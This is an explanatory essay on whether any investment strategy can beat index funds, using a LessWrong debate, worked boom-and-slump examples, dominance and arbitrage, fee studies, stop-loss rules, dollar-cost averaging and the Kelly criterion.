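# Can one investment strategy beat all others? Index funds, claims of dominance and the problem of picking winners in advance

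## What does it mean to call an investment strategy the best?

An investment strategy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to hold at each moment given what the investor knows then. Keeping everything in a savings account is a strategy, and so is buying, every January, the ten shares that rose most in the previous year. Buying the shares that will rise most in the coming year is not a strategy, because nobody knows in advance which shares those will be. Investors judge a strategy by its return, the percentage by which the money grows or shrinks over a period, including dividends and interest. They usually compare that return with the return of a benchmark, which is another strategy used as a yardstick.

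For shares, the usual benchmark is an index fund, which holds a whole market, or a published list of its stocks, in proportion to their market value. If one company makes up 5% of the value of the list, the fund puts 5% of its money in that company. The fund's managers don't have to judge companies. *Capitalist Manifesto*, a paper on how index funds work, notes that they only need to trade to keep the holdings in proportion, which keeps costs down. Index funds are about fifty years old. The economist Paul Samuelson had suggested that, since professionals did not seem able to beat the market, somebody should sell ordinary people the whole market for a low fee. *Why the world's biggest investor backs the simplest investment*, a BBC article, recounts that John Bogle, who had just founded the fund company Vanguard, took up the idea in August 1976. Investors were slow to buy the fund, and it was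 nicknamed "Bogle's Folly".

Index funds have become a standard recommendation for people who do not want to study investing. Recommending them is different from claiming that nothing else is better, but people who argue about index funds often switch between the two without noticing.

One example of the argument began on 27 June 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *Public Service Announcement Collection* (2013) on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. It was a list of short pieces of advice on subjects from programming to sex. In one item, he wrote that most of the personal-finance industry is parasitic or deluded, and that economic theory and measurement both favour index funds, which deliver "the best returns you can get without huge amounts of effort". A commenter who identified as an academic economist agreed, provided that the fund has low fees, tracks something large, and is held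 in a pension plan or other tax-favoured account. Another commenter thought the item was wrong, or at least much too simple.

This objector had two complaints. The first was that most people take "index fund" to mean a fund that tracks the S&P 500, a list of about 500 of the largest American companies. The objector asked why the fund should hold only those companies and not also bonds, European shares, emerging markets, commodities or property. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Are Index Funds Still a Good Investment*, similarly separates a fund that owns the entire investable world from funds that cover one country, one industry or only the biggest firms, and finds it hard to fault the worldwide one. The objector's second complaint was that "best returns" means little until somebody specifies how uncertain the returns are and how much uncertainty the investor can bear.

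A defender of the advice answered that index funds are clearly right for people without special knowledge, and recommended a Vanguard fund that covers the whole American stock market. The objector again asked which market, then asked whether the same investment would be best for three imaginary people without special knowledge: a 25-year-old graduate student in Singapore with $5,000, a 65-year-old Canadian with about $5 million saved for retirement, and a 40-year-old Indian with ten lakh (one million) rupees who plans to open a business in a couple of years. The objector concluded that "finance is hard" and that no single recommendation suits everyone.

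The two never settled the question. Each asked the other for data on who does well, and neither produced much. They were also largely defending and attacking different claims, which a small example with made-up numbers can distinguish.

### A boom, a slump and three investments

Suppose next year has a 60% chance of a boom and a 40% chance of a slump. An investor can hold cash, an index fund or the shares of one technology company, or put a third of the money in each.

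| Holding | Boom (60%) | Slump (40%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | +2% | +2% | 2% |
| Index fund | +12% | −8% | 4% |
| Technology stock | +30% | −45% | 0% |
| A third in each | +14.7% | −17% | 2% |

The expected return is the average of the returns in the two futures, weighted by their probabilities. For the index fund it is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 8 = 7.2 − 3.2 = 4. For the technology stock it is 18 − 18 = 0.

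The index fund has the highest expected return in the table, so it is the best choice *ex ante* (before the outcome is known), but it never has the highest return *ex post* (after the outcome is known). The technology stock beats it by 18 points in a boom, and cash beats it by 10 points in a slump. Buying the index fund is still not a mistake, because investors have to choose before they know which will happen. Someone who could see the future would hold the technology stock in booms and cash in slumps, and would earn 18.8% on average, but no real investor can follow that strategy.

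The table also covers a person with no view about which investment will do better. That person follows the null strategy, which could mean leaving the money in cash, buying the index, or splitting the money equally among the available investments. On these numbers, the equal split has the same expected return as cash and can lose 17% along the way. Advice to "just do the neutral thing" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which strategy counts as neutral, and that is partly a matter of custom. The objector on LessWrong pointed out that the S&P 500 was not the default way to save for retirement fifty years earlier. It could hardly have been, since Bogle's fund did not open until more than a decade after that.

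#### Why a higher return is not yet an edge

An investor can easily beat the index fund's 4% on average without knowing anything that others do not. The objector's simplest method was to borrow. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows another $100 at 2% and puts all $200 into the index fund. A boom then brings 2 × 12 − 2 = 22%, and a slump brings 2 × (−8) − 2 = −18%. The expected return is 6%, so the investor has "beaten the market" on average by making the same bet at double the size.

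For this reason, edge (professionals call it "alpha") is defined more narrowly as a strategy's expected return above its benchmark, after costs and after allowing for risk. A simple way to allow for risk is to compare the strategy with a blend of the index fund and cash, or of the index fund and borrowed money, that swings just as widely. The borrower's position is such a blend, so its edge is zero, as is that of cash. The technology stock swings far more than the index fund and returns less on average, so its edge is negative. The equal split includes that stock, so its edge is negative too.

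Whether to hold cash or the index fund then depends on the investor. The index fund has an expected gain of 7.2 and an expected loss of 3.2. For someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it is worth 7.2 − 6.4 = 0.8, well below the 2 that cash delivers for certain. The index fund is the better choice only for investors who weigh losses less than about 1.6 times as heavily as gains, so two people can choose differently without either making an error.

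### Five claims about beating the index

With these terms in hand, here are five things that people may mean when they argue about whether anything beats the index.

1. Some strategy will turn out to have beaten the index.
2. Some strategy has a positive edge over the index now.
3. We can name such a strategy now.
4. The index beats every alternative.
5. No alternative that we can name beats the index.

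Some strategy will almost certainly turn out to have beaten the index. An index fund's return is a weighted average of the returns of its stocks, so unless all of them do equally well, at least one does better than the average. Anyone could have decided on the first of January to hold only that stock. Similarly, in each of the table's two futures, some strategy beats the index fund, even though no strategy in the table has a positive edge. The existence of a winner afterwards therefore does not imply that any strategy had an edge beforehand, though people often infer this from the success of a particular company.

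An edge does not guarantee a win, either. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 80% of booms and 80% of slumps. She buys the technology stock when she expects a boom and holds cash when she expects a slump. Her expected return is about 11.7%, and her returns vary a little more than twice as much as the index fund's. An index position enlarged with borrowed money to vary as much would have an expected return of about 6.4%, so her edge is about five percentage points. Still, in 8 years out of 100, she will expect a boom, get a slump and lose 45%.

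The forecaster also shows that an edge can exist without our being able to name the strategy that has it. Suppose a hundred other people in her town also claim to foresee booms, but simply buy the technology stock every year. When a boom comes, she and the hundred will most likely all report the same 30% return. She has an edge, but a neighbour with one year of results has no good way to find it. How many years of results he would need is a statistical question, and the answer is usually more than he would like. The forecaster may have excellent reasons to trust her own method, so she may be able to name it as a strategy with an edge when her neighbour can't.

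"The index beats every alternative" can be a prediction about results or a claim about prospects. As a prediction, it is false in both futures of the table, and the arithmetic of averages makes it false in nearly every real year. As a claim about prospects, it means that no alternative has a positive edge. (Taken literally, "beats" also rules out ties, but the claim is not meant to deny that a second index fund with the same stocks and fee would tie.) This implies that we cannot name a better alternative, but being unable to name one does not imply that none exists. In the forecaster's town, a better alternative exists that her neighbours cannot name.

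In the LessWrong thread, the defender of index funds thought that Warren Buffett had outperformed the market by being more rational than other people, but that most savers aren't qualified to judge which money managers are rational enough. On this view, some investors can beat the index, but most of us can't identify them. The critic of index-fund advice doubted that such an edge exists, though neither side seems to have remarked on this contrast. The critic replied that successful people who were merely lucky have equally persuasive stories, and that if Buffett's fortune shows that buying underpriced companies works, then George Soros's fortune shows that currency speculation works.

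#### The order of the words

The claim that there is a winning strategy in every future can mean two things. It can mean that once we know the future, we can name the strategy that does best in it. This is true of every future in the table, where the technology stock wins in the boom and cash wins in the slump. It can also mean that one strategy, chosen before we know the future, does best whatever happens, and no strategy in the table does that. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that every marathon has a winner doesn't imply that the same runner wins them all.

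Investors have to choose a strategy before they know how markets will perform. This would not matter if one strategy did at least as well as its rival in every possible future and better in some, which economists call dominance. Whether one strategy could dominate all others is a large, separate question.

The objector's example of the three savers makes the same point about people instead of futures. There may well be a suitable strategy for every investor, but it doesn't follow that one strategy suits them all. The objector was resisting that inference when repeatedly asked for a single recommendation.

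### Strong claims and good advice

In logic, one claim is stronger than another if it implies the other but the other does not imply it, however confidently or emphatically either is stated. The stronger claim rules out more possibilities, so it needs more support. "Nothing beats the index" is stronger than "nothing I can name beats the index" because it also rules out successful forecasters I don't know about.

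An investor needs much more support to believe that no better strategy than an index fund exists than to believe that she can't name one. She can be fairly sure she can't name one if she has gone through the candidates she has heard of and found the reasons for them poor. To be sure that none exists, she needs an argument that covers every possible strategy, including secret ones and ones nobody has invented yet. Whether the theory and data behind index funds provide such an argument is a separate question. "Nothing beats the index" implies "nothing I can name beats the index", so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that some strategy has an edge and a 5% chance that she could identify one, she should give the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 95%.

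Claims tend to gain strength as people repeat them. Yudkowsky's original sentence was fairly modest. It compared index funds with what one can get "without huge amounts of effort", which leaves out everyone who makes huge efforts. Further down the thread in *Public Service Announcement Collection*, another commenter asserted that it would never be worthwhile for the personal investor to try to beat the market. An objector pointed out that this goes much further than saying the average private investor in American shares will not beat the S&P 500, since it covers every private investor in every market, and some of the many markets are small and inefficient. The commenter replied that the sentence had meant the typical layman, and that spelling out every qualification makes a sentence harder to read. It does, but leaving out the qualifications here turned a defensible claim into an indefensible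 one.

Advice is good if it is better than the other things the person receiving it could realistically do, whereas a claim about all strategies is false if there is a single exception. A strategy that she has no means of finding is not a realistic option. So "buy the index" can be good advice for the forecaster's neighbours even though "nothing beats the index" is false in their town.

It can also be bad advice when nothing has an edge over the index. The Indian saver has a million rupees and plans to open a business in two years. If each year is an independent draw from the table, the index fund has an expected return of about 8.2% over the two years, against 4% for cash. But it finishes ahead of cash only if both years are booms, which has a probability of 36%. After one boom and one slump it is up 3%, one percentage point less than cash, and after two slumps he has about 846,000 rupees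 left. If the business cannot open on less than a million, he should probably keep the money in cash. He can decide this from the date he needs the money, without any view about which investments are good.

The objector had good grounds for that, but also made a universal claim, that good general-purpose recommendations for personal investing do not exist. This claim is strong in the sense above, and the objector's own concessions weaken it. Asked for recommendations, the objector listed several choices that were "not horrible", among them the defender's fund, short-term US government debt, and an even mix of good corporate bonds and a broad index of American shares. The objector compared each to the official food pyramid, which is tolerable advice but ideal for nobody. A defender of defaults can accept all of this. The index fund's defender replied that the improvement doesn't justify the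 work of finding out what the right answer depends on, so people are better off with a decent default that they can abandon after doing some research.

That is a claim about costs and gains, so whether it is true depends on the size of the savings. If careful tailoring adds one percentage point a year, the student in Singapore gains $50 a year, which is little reward for even a weekend of reading, while the retired Canadian gains $50,000.

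## Can one strategy beat every alternative in every future?

A strategy that beat every alternative in every future would be the best choice for everyone, regardless of their expectations or how much they mind losing money. No such strategy exists, because it would have to hold the share that rises most in each future, and nobody knows in advance which share that will be.

However, one strategy can beat a particular alternative in every future. This is more common than one might expect, and many people hold the losing alternative.

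### Ranking two strategies

One strategy dominates another if it costs no more, does at least as well in every possible future and does better in at least one. Suppose next year will bring a slump, an ordinary year or a boom, each with a probability of one third. Two funds hold the same shares, but one charges a dollar more. A $100 investment then becomes:

| Fund | Slump | Ordinary year | Boom |
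|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $90 | $105 | $120 |
| Costly | $89 | $104 | $119 |

Plain dominates Costly, so everyone who prefers more money to less must prefer Plain, whatever else they disagree about. The ranking would be the same if the chance of a slump were 90%.

Now compare Plain with a fund that does well when most others do badly.

| Fund | Slump | Ordinary year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $90 | $105 | $120 |
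| Contrary | $118 | $89 | $104 |

Plain does not dominate Contrary, because Contrary pays $28 more in a slump. But an investor who cares only about how likely she is to end up with each sum should choose Plain, which gives her equal chances of $90, $105 and $120, while Contrary gives her equal chances of $89, $104 and $118. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Pelsser and Vorst (1996), in *Transaction costs and efficiency of portfolio strategies*, define it by the chance of ending with a given sum or less, which is never higher for the better strategy and is lower for at least one sum. For example, the chance of ending with $104 or less is one third with Plain and two thirds with Contrary.

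Investors must agree with this ranking if they prefer more money to less, accept the probabilities and don't care in which future the money arrives. A builder who expects to lose his job in a slump does care, and could sensibly choose Contrary. The ranking also fails if a slump becomes much more likely than a boom.

A third fund, Steady, has the same average as Plain but varies less.

| Fund | Slump | Ordinary year | Boom |
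|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $90 | $105 | $120 |
| Steady | $95 | $105 | $115 |

Neither fund has first-order dominance here, because Steady has the better worst case and Plain has the better best case. Steady does have second-order stochastic dominance. When the outcomes are equally likely, we can check this by comparing the funds' averages over the worst outcome, the worst two and all three. Steady's averages are $95, $100 and $105, and Plain's are $90, $97.50 and $105, so Steady's are never lower. Everyone who accepts the probabilities, cares only about final wealth and dislikes risk must rank Steady at least as high as Plain. But someone who owes $120 next year and will lose his house if he pays any less should choose Plain, because only Plain can reach $120.

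A strategy is undominated, or admissible, if no other available strategy dominates it, so whether it is undominated depends on which alternatives are available. In the earlier example of a boom and a slump, cash returned 2% in both, the index fund +12% or −8%, and the technology stock +30% or −45%. None of the three dominates another. But if an investor can borrow at 2%, she can borrow $180 for every $100 she has and invest the full $280 in the index fund. This returns 30% in a boom and −26% in a slump, so it matches the technology stock in a boom and beats it by 19 percentage points in a slump. The technology stock is therefore undominated only for people who can't borrow that cheaply.

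### Why traders remove dominance

If people could freely trade Plain and Costly at $100 each, the ranking would not last, because they could sell short. Short selling means borrowing an investment, selling it, and later buying it back to return it to the lender.

1. A trader borrows a holding of Costly and sells it for $100.
2. She uses the $100 to buy Plain.
3. After a year, she sells Plain for $90, $105 or $120. She buys back Costly for $89, $104 or $119 and returns it. Whatever happened, she keeps $1.
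4. She used none of her own money and could not lose, so she repeats the trade on as large a scale as she can, and other traders copy her.
5. Their buying raises the price of Plain and their selling lowers the price of Costly, until the trade stops paying.

If the interest rate is 2%, the trade stops making money once Costly is about 98 cents cheaper than Plain, because 98 cents today grows to about a dollar by next year. If Plain still costs $100, then $100 buys slightly more than one unit of Costly, which will be worth $89.88, $105.03 or $120.18 next year. That is less than Plain in a slump and more in the other two futures, so neither fund dominates the other.

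An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, can't lose money and might make some. According to the lecture notes *Arbitrage and Dominance*, an arbitrage dominates the portfolio that holds nothing.

The same reasoning gives a price for the technology stock. In the boom-and-slump market, the prices of cash and the index fund imply a state price of about 49.02 cents for each outcome, which is the cost today of a dollar paid only in that outcome. The index fund will be worth $112 in a boom or $92 in a slump, and 49.02 cents times their sum, 204, gives its price of $100. The technology stock will be worth $130 or $55, so it should cost about $90.69. Traders who could borrow at 2% would sell it short at $100 until its price fell to that level, at which it would return +43% or −39%.

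Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, set out the general theorem. A market has no arbitrage exactly when a dollar in each possible future can be given a positive price that is consistent with the price of everything on sale. They also point out that if there is an arbitrage, any portfolio can be improved by adding it, and improved again by adding more. So in a market with free trading, no portfolio can beat all the rest, because either no portfolio dominates another of the same price or every portfolio is dominated by another.

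This argument assumes that traders can sell short, that trading costs them nothing, and that enough of them have the money to move prices. Dybvig and Ross also leave out taxes, differences in what people know, and investments sold only in large units. If borrowing and selling Costly cost more than a dollar, nobody would make the trade. *No free lunch for markets with multiple numéraires* (Carassus, 2021) models a bank whose trading desks each deal in their own market and can't bet against one another. If nobody can sell in the more expensive market while buying in the cheaper one, two assets with identical payoffs can keep different prices indefinitely.

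### Identical funds with different fees

Savers are most likely to encounter dominance when choosing between index funds. Funds that track the same index hold the same shares, so before fees they earn almost the same return in every future. If $10,000 earns 7% a year before fees for 30 years, it grows to about $75,500 in a fund that charges 0.03% a year and to about $57,400 in one that charges 1%. If the shares earn nothing for 30 years, the cheap fund leaves about $9,900 and the expensive one about $7,400. Dominance is harder to establish over funds that pick stocks, because they hold different shares and could end up ahead despite their fees.

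Traders can't remove this gap, because an ordinary index mutual fund issues and buys back its own shares at the value of the stocks it holds. The share price therefore doesn't fall to make up for a high fee, and nobody can sell the shares short. The gap matters less only if customers leave the expensive funds, and many don't. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, calculated that in 2007, private investors in S&P 500 index funds paid $206 million more in running costs than they would have in the cheapest fund without a sales charge, an excess equal to 58% of their total running costs.

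The fund industry replied that investors are also paying for advice and customer service. Choi and his colleagues therefore ran an experiment that offered neither. They gave 730 people the prospectuses of four real S&P 500 index funds and asked each to divide an imaginary $10,000 among the funds. The participants were 391 Harvard staff members, 252 students at the Wharton business school (nearly all on the MBA course) and 87 others, mostly college students. Each staff member received whatever their portfolio gained in September 2007. The students had taken part two years earlier, and one of them, drawn at random, received a year's gain on their portfolio.

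Since all four funds followed the same index, the right answer was to put everything into the one with the lowest fees. Some of the subjects also received a one-page sheet listing the fees.

| Group | Lowest possible fee | Fee if chosen at random | Average fee paid | Average fee with the sheet | Chose only the cheapest fund | Same, with the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $431 | $456 | $432 | 3% | 9% |
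| MBA students | $309 | $443 | $421 | $366 | 6% | 19% |
| College students | $309 | $443 | $431 | $410 | 0% | 10% |

The staff did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, although they were well educated and reported spending about 14 minutes on the prospectuses. Staff and college students ranked past performance as the most important factor and put fees fifth and eighth, respectively. But the prospectuses gave each fund's return since its launch, and the funds had launched at different times, so their returns were not comparable. One of the expensive funds had started when the S&P 500 stood at 757, and the cheapest when it stood at 1,047, so the expensive one appeared to have done much better. When the researchers gave college students a sheet that highlighted these returns, their average fee rose by $55.

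Explaining that all such funds copy the same index lowered the staff's average fee by only $15, a difference that may have been due to chance. The researchers had chosen funds with high sales charges and made sure the expensive ones had better-looking records, so the experiment doesn't measure how often savers make this mistake with an ordinary choice of funds. It does show that educated people can fail to recognize a dominated option even with the fees in front of them.

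Some employees turn down free money in much the same way. Many American employers add to what their staff put into a retirement account, up to a limit. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, up to 6% of pay, someone who earns $50,000 and puts in $3,000 receives another $1,500. A young employee may have a reason to refuse, since taking the money out early usually brings a tax penalty. But for employees over 59½ whose employer's contribution is already theirs to keep, passing up the extra money is a dominated choice, because they can pay the money in, collect the extra and take it all out again without a penalty.

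Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied employees in this position. At the average firm, 36% contributed too little to collect their full employer match, and they lost an average of $507 a year, or 1.6% of their pay. The researchers sent some of them a survey that explained what they were losing. Those who completed it raised their contributions by 0.67% of income, a change too small to distinguish from chance. No trader can take advantage of this either, because nobody else can claim an employee's match.

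### Stop-loss rules

Many investors use a stop-loss rule, which means they sell their shares if the price falls to a set level. Dybvig (1988), in *Inefficient Dynamic Portfolio Strategies or How to Throw Away a Million Dollars*, showed that for popular rules of this kind, another portfolio can give the same chances of each outcome for less money.

In an example from Pelsser and Vorst, a share costs $16, and its price either doubles or halves in each of four periods, with equal probability. Cash earns no interest. An investor buys one share and sells it if the price falls to $8. She ends up with $8 with probability 10/16, $16 with probability 2/16, $64 with probability 3/16 and $256 with probability 1/16.

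On one of the sixteen paths the price can take, it goes up, down, up and down, ending at $16 without ever touching $8, so she has $16. On another, it goes down and then up three times, ending at $64, but she sold after the first fall and has only $8. The two paths are equally likely, but a dollar paid only on the first costs 4/81 of a dollar today, while a dollar paid only on the second costs 2/81. The first costs more because shares return more than cash on average in this market, which makes a dollar more expensive on paths where the share price ends low.

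She is therefore buying her extra $8 on the more expensive path. If she instead has $8 on the path that ends at $16 and $16 on the path that ends at $64, her chances of each outcome are unchanged. She saves 8 × 2/81, or about 20 cents, so the plan costs about $15.80 instead of $16. If she keeps the 20 cents in cash, she spends the same $16 and gets a better distribution of outcomes, so the new plan first-order dominates the stop-loss rule.

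The new plan does not beat the rule in every future, since the investor is worse off if the price goes up, down, up and down. That is why traders don't remove the difference. Someone who bought the new plan and sold the old one short would lose nearly $8 on that path. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to an investor who especially needs money when the market ends low. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) shows more generally that, for investors who care only about the distribution of outcomes, a plan is as cheap as possible if and only if its payoff rises with the final value of the market.

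With more realistic numbers (an 8% interest rate, a 16% expected return on shares and price swings of 20% a year), Dybvig estimated that a stop-loss rule could waste about 1% of the money invested over a year. Pelsser and Vorst replied that the cheaper alternative needs far more trading, because the investor must adjust her holdings in nearly every period. With the stop-loss rule, she trades at most once after her first purchase. In a version with 18 periods and no trading costs, the stop-loss plan cost $16.00 and the alternative cost $15.97. When each trade cost 0.5% of its value, the stop-loss plan cost $16.02 and the alternative cost $16.10.

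So quite modest trading costs erase the advantage, at least for the alternative they tested. They couldn't rule out that some other plan would still beat the stop-loss rule, because finding the cheapest plan becomes very difficult once trading costs money. Dybvig's argument also relies on investors knowing the probabilities and being able to buy any pattern of payoffs. *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets* (2022) shows that in some markets, no one can construct the cheapest plan for a given distribution. In *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity*, Bernard, Junike and colleagues (2024) deal with unknown probabilities by looking for the cheapest plan that is good enough even in the worst case. I think the result is a better reason to doubt that a stop-loss rule is clever than to pay for a complicated replacement.

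### Investing a sum in instalments

Someone who receives $12,000 is often told that investing $1,000 a month in shares, known as dollar-cost averaging, is safer than investing everything at once. The usual argument is that instalments protect the investor from buying everything at a temporarily high price. Constantinides (1979) set out to refute this argument in *A Note on the Suboptimality of Dollar-Cost Averaging as an Investment Policy*.

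Suppose Ann has $12,000 in cash and Ben has just inherited $12,000 in shares. They are alike in every other way, trading is free, and both eventually want to hold half their money in shares. If Ann should move into shares gradually, Ben should move out of them gradually. Unexpected Value's blog post *Constantinides's Argument* (2008) stresses this symmetry. But then Ann would hold hardly any shares this month and Ben would hold almost nothing else. Since either could switch to the other's position in minutes, they can't both be holding the right amount. Consumerist's *What Is Dollar-Cost Averaging And Why Is It Bunk?* (2007) quotes Constantinides as writing that both investors "face the same prospects irrespective of the composition of their endowment".

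Constantinides also objected that a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to what the investor learns. An investor who is free to change her mind can always follow the schedule if it still looks right, so committing to it can't improve her prospects.

The instalments also spread the risk badly over the year. Ann would have $1,000 in shares in the first month, $2,000 in the second, and so on up to $12,000, for an average of $6,500. Suppose she instead put in $6,500 on the first day and kept her holding at that level all year. If each month's return has the same average and spread and doesn't depend on earlier months, her expected gain is the same. But the variance of her gain is proportional to the sum of the squares of her monthly holdings, which, in thousands of dollars, is 650 for the instalments and 507 for the constant holding. The standard deviation of her gain is therefore about 12% smaller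 with the constant holding. If the monthly returns also follow a bell curve, the constant holding has second-order dominance over the instalments.

An investor who buys in equal instalments gets more shares when they are cheap, so her average cost is below the average price, as defenders of instalments often point out. But this doesn't raise her expected return.

| Price next month | Average price | Her average cost | Value of instalments | Value if all invested now |
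|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $13.33 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Her average cost is below the average price both times, but she comes out ahead only when the price falls. Hayley (2015), in *Cognitive error in the measurement of investment returns*, concludes that this mistake about average cost is the most plausible reason for the method's popularity. He also shows that the method is inefficient whatever the investor's attitude to risk, because other strategies can produce the same outcomes with less starting capital. An older paper, *Nobody Gains from Dollar Cost Averaging Analytical, Numerical and Empirical Results*, found that buying and holding did better in comparisons using graphs, historical returns and simulations.

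None of this applies to people who invest part of their wages each month, since they never had the whole sum to invest. Someone who is too nervous to invest $12,000 at once, and would otherwise leave it in cash for a decade, may well be better off investing in instalments, even though investing a suitable amount today would be a better plan if they were willing to do it.

### Bad advice without best advice

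We can prove that a piece of advice is bad by finding one better alternative, but to prove that it is best, we have to compare it with every alternative, and usually some of them will do better in some future. So we can often show that advice is bad without knowing what advice is best. For example, a saver in an S&P 500 fund that charges 1% should prefer one that charges 0.03%, even if we don't know whether she should own shares at all.

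Dominance narrows the choice, but it leaves a great deal open. In the boom-and-slump market, a saver can split her money between cash and the index fund in any proportion, and none of these mixtures dominates another. Each extra dollar in the index fund gains more in a boom and loses more in a slump. (Mathematicians have also proved, under certain assumptions, that some portfolios beat the market over long enough periods, but that is a different kind of claim.)

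Which undominated strategy suits an investor depends on how much she minds losing money, how soon she will need it, and what other income she has. A builder who may lose his job in a slump has reason to hold fewer shares than a civil servant with the same savings, even if they feel the same about risk. He also has reason to avoid shares in building companies.

Taxes can change which strategies are dominated. Suppose a 90-year-old American has $10,000 in the fund that charges 1%, which she bought long ago for $2,000. If she moves to the cheaper fund, she may owe $1,200, a 15% tax on her $8,000 gain. If she keeps the fund until she dies, her heirs will generally owe no tax on that gain. The cheaper fund would save her about $97 a year, so she would need to live about twelve more years to make up the tax. The expensive fund is dominated for a 30-year-old with new money to invest, but probably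 not for her.

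## Is any strategy certain to win in the long run?

Over a single year, hardly any strategy is certain to beat another. Mathematicians have proved two much stronger results for longer periods. A gambler who knows the odds can size her bets so that she eventually overtakes anyone who keeps staking a different share of their wealth. If a stock market meets two conditions, some portfolios are certain to be ahead of the whole market by a date that one can calculate in advance. Whether an investor can use these results depends on what she has to know beforehand and how long she can wait.

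### Staking a tenth of one's wealth

Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and a gambler can bet any part of her wealth on heads at even money, as often as she likes. Each dollar she bets gains ten cents on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by betting everything every time. But then the first tails leaves her with nothing, and her chance of lasting ten tosses is about 0.25%.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what she should do if she wants her money to grow as fast as possible. Wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. After many bets, the logarithm of her wealth has therefore grown by roughly the number of bets times the average change per bet. If she always stakes a fraction f of her wealth, that average is

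0.55 × log(1 + f) + 0.45 × log(1 − f).

Her long-run growth rate is highest when 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.10. She should stake a tenth of her wealth each time, which makes her money grow by about 0.5% per bet over the long run.

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Typical (median) result of $100 after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | $100 |
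| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | $4,260 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% | $14,970 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% | $87 |
| 30% | 3% | −1.6% | less than a cent |

Staking 20% doubles the average gain but eliminates the growth. A gambler who wins one such bet and loses the next has 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of what she started with, and the extra heads only just make up for this loss.

The gambler using Kelly's rule may need many bets to get ahead. After 100 tosses, she has less than she started with if 52 or fewer were heads, which happens about 31% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, she still has a 6% chance of being behind someone who never bet. That chance shrinks towards zero as she keeps betting, but no number of bets makes her certain to be ahead.

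### What no rival can do

The growth-optimal portfolio applies Kelly's rule to investing by holding, at each moment, the mixture with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. Fernholz and Karatzas (2008) show in *Stochastic Portfolio Theory* that the expected ratio of any other strategy's wealth to this portfolio's wealth is at most 1 on every future date.

We can check this for the coin. A rival who stakes a fraction f has (1 + f)/1.1 times the Kelly gambler's wealth after heads and (1 − f)/0.9 times after tails. Since 0.55/1.1 and 0.45/0.9 are both one half, whatever the rival stakes, the average ratio is ½(1 + f) + ½(1 − f) = 1.

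It follows that no rival can be certain to end up ahead of the Kelly gambler, because the ratio would then average more than 1. Nor can any rival have more than a 10% chance of ending up ten times as rich. Fernholz and Karatzas point out that the first guarantee also holds for any portfolio that maximises the expected value of some measure that rises with wealth, which includes many cautious portfolios.

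Despite the theorem, a rival can be more likely than not to finish a single round ahead of the Kelly gambler. One who stakes 11% is ahead of her after one toss whenever the coin lands heads, which is 55% of the time. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover showed in 1980 that she can prevent this by making a fair trade before the toss, swapping her $100 for a random sum that is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $200. No rival then has more than a 50% chance of finishing ahead of her.

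To prove this, suppose the rival would have finished with X times her wealth without the swap. With the swap, his chance of finishing ahead is X/2 (or 1, if X is above 2). Since X averages at most 1, his overall chance is at most 50%. For a rival who stakes everything, X is 1.82 after heads and 0 after tails, so the swap lowers his chance from 55% to exactly 50%. Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, says this shows that Kelly's rule is "competitively optimal".

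### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, whose suggestion helped inspire the first index fund, argued for years that none of this gives people a reason to follow Kelly's rule. In a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable, he said that the fastest growth is one goal among many, and that investing for longer doesn't make it everyone's goal.

An investor might accept a 50% chance of losing a third of her money only if she also has a 50% chance of doubling it. This fits an investor who wants the average of 1/wealth to be as low as possible. If she starts with one unit of wealth and follows Kelly's rule for one toss, that average is 0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 1. If she doesn't bet, it is also 1. Both averages are still 1 after a thousand tosses or a million. So she is indifferent between Kelly's rule and never betting, although she knows that Kelly's rule will almost certainly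 leave her far richer in the end. As she keeps playing, the rare bad runs become less likely but also worse, and she dislikes them enough to cancel out the gains. She would rather stake about 5% of her wealth each time, however long the game lasts.

Defenders of the rule usually answer that it is a fact about growth and was never meant as a theory of what people want. They can add that growth serves other goals. Fernholz and Karatzas cite a proof that, when the odds never change, the portfolio with the fastest growth also has the shortest expected time to reach a given sum, but also a proof that an investor who wants the best chance of reaching the sum before her wealth falls to some floor should maximise a different quantity.

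Another common reply is to stake half of what Kelly's rule recommends. In the coin game, this keeps three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of being behind a non-gambler after 1,000 bets from 6% to about 1%. The advice is sensible, but anyone who gives it concedes Samuelson's point, because it gives up some growth in exchange for smaller swings in wealth.

### Knowing the odds

Kelly's rule also needs the true probabilities, and small mistakes about them are expensive. Suppose the gambler has to estimate the coin's bias from 100 practice tosses. About 18% of the time she will see 60 or more heads, conclude that she should stake at least 20%, and get no growth. If the coin is fair and she stakes 10%, she loses about 0.5% per bet.

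Investors are in a worse position than this gambler. In the earlier market with booms and slumps, cash returns 2% and the index fund returns +12% or −8%. If the chance of a boom is 60%, the growth-optimal portfolio borrows money to put 204% of the investor's wealth into the index fund. If the chance is 55%, it puts in 102%, almost the same as simply holding the fund. If the chance is 50%, it holds only cash. Even a century of independent years would typically leave an error of about five percentage points in the estimated chance of a boom, so an investor could not confidently tell which of these three portfolios was growth-optimal.

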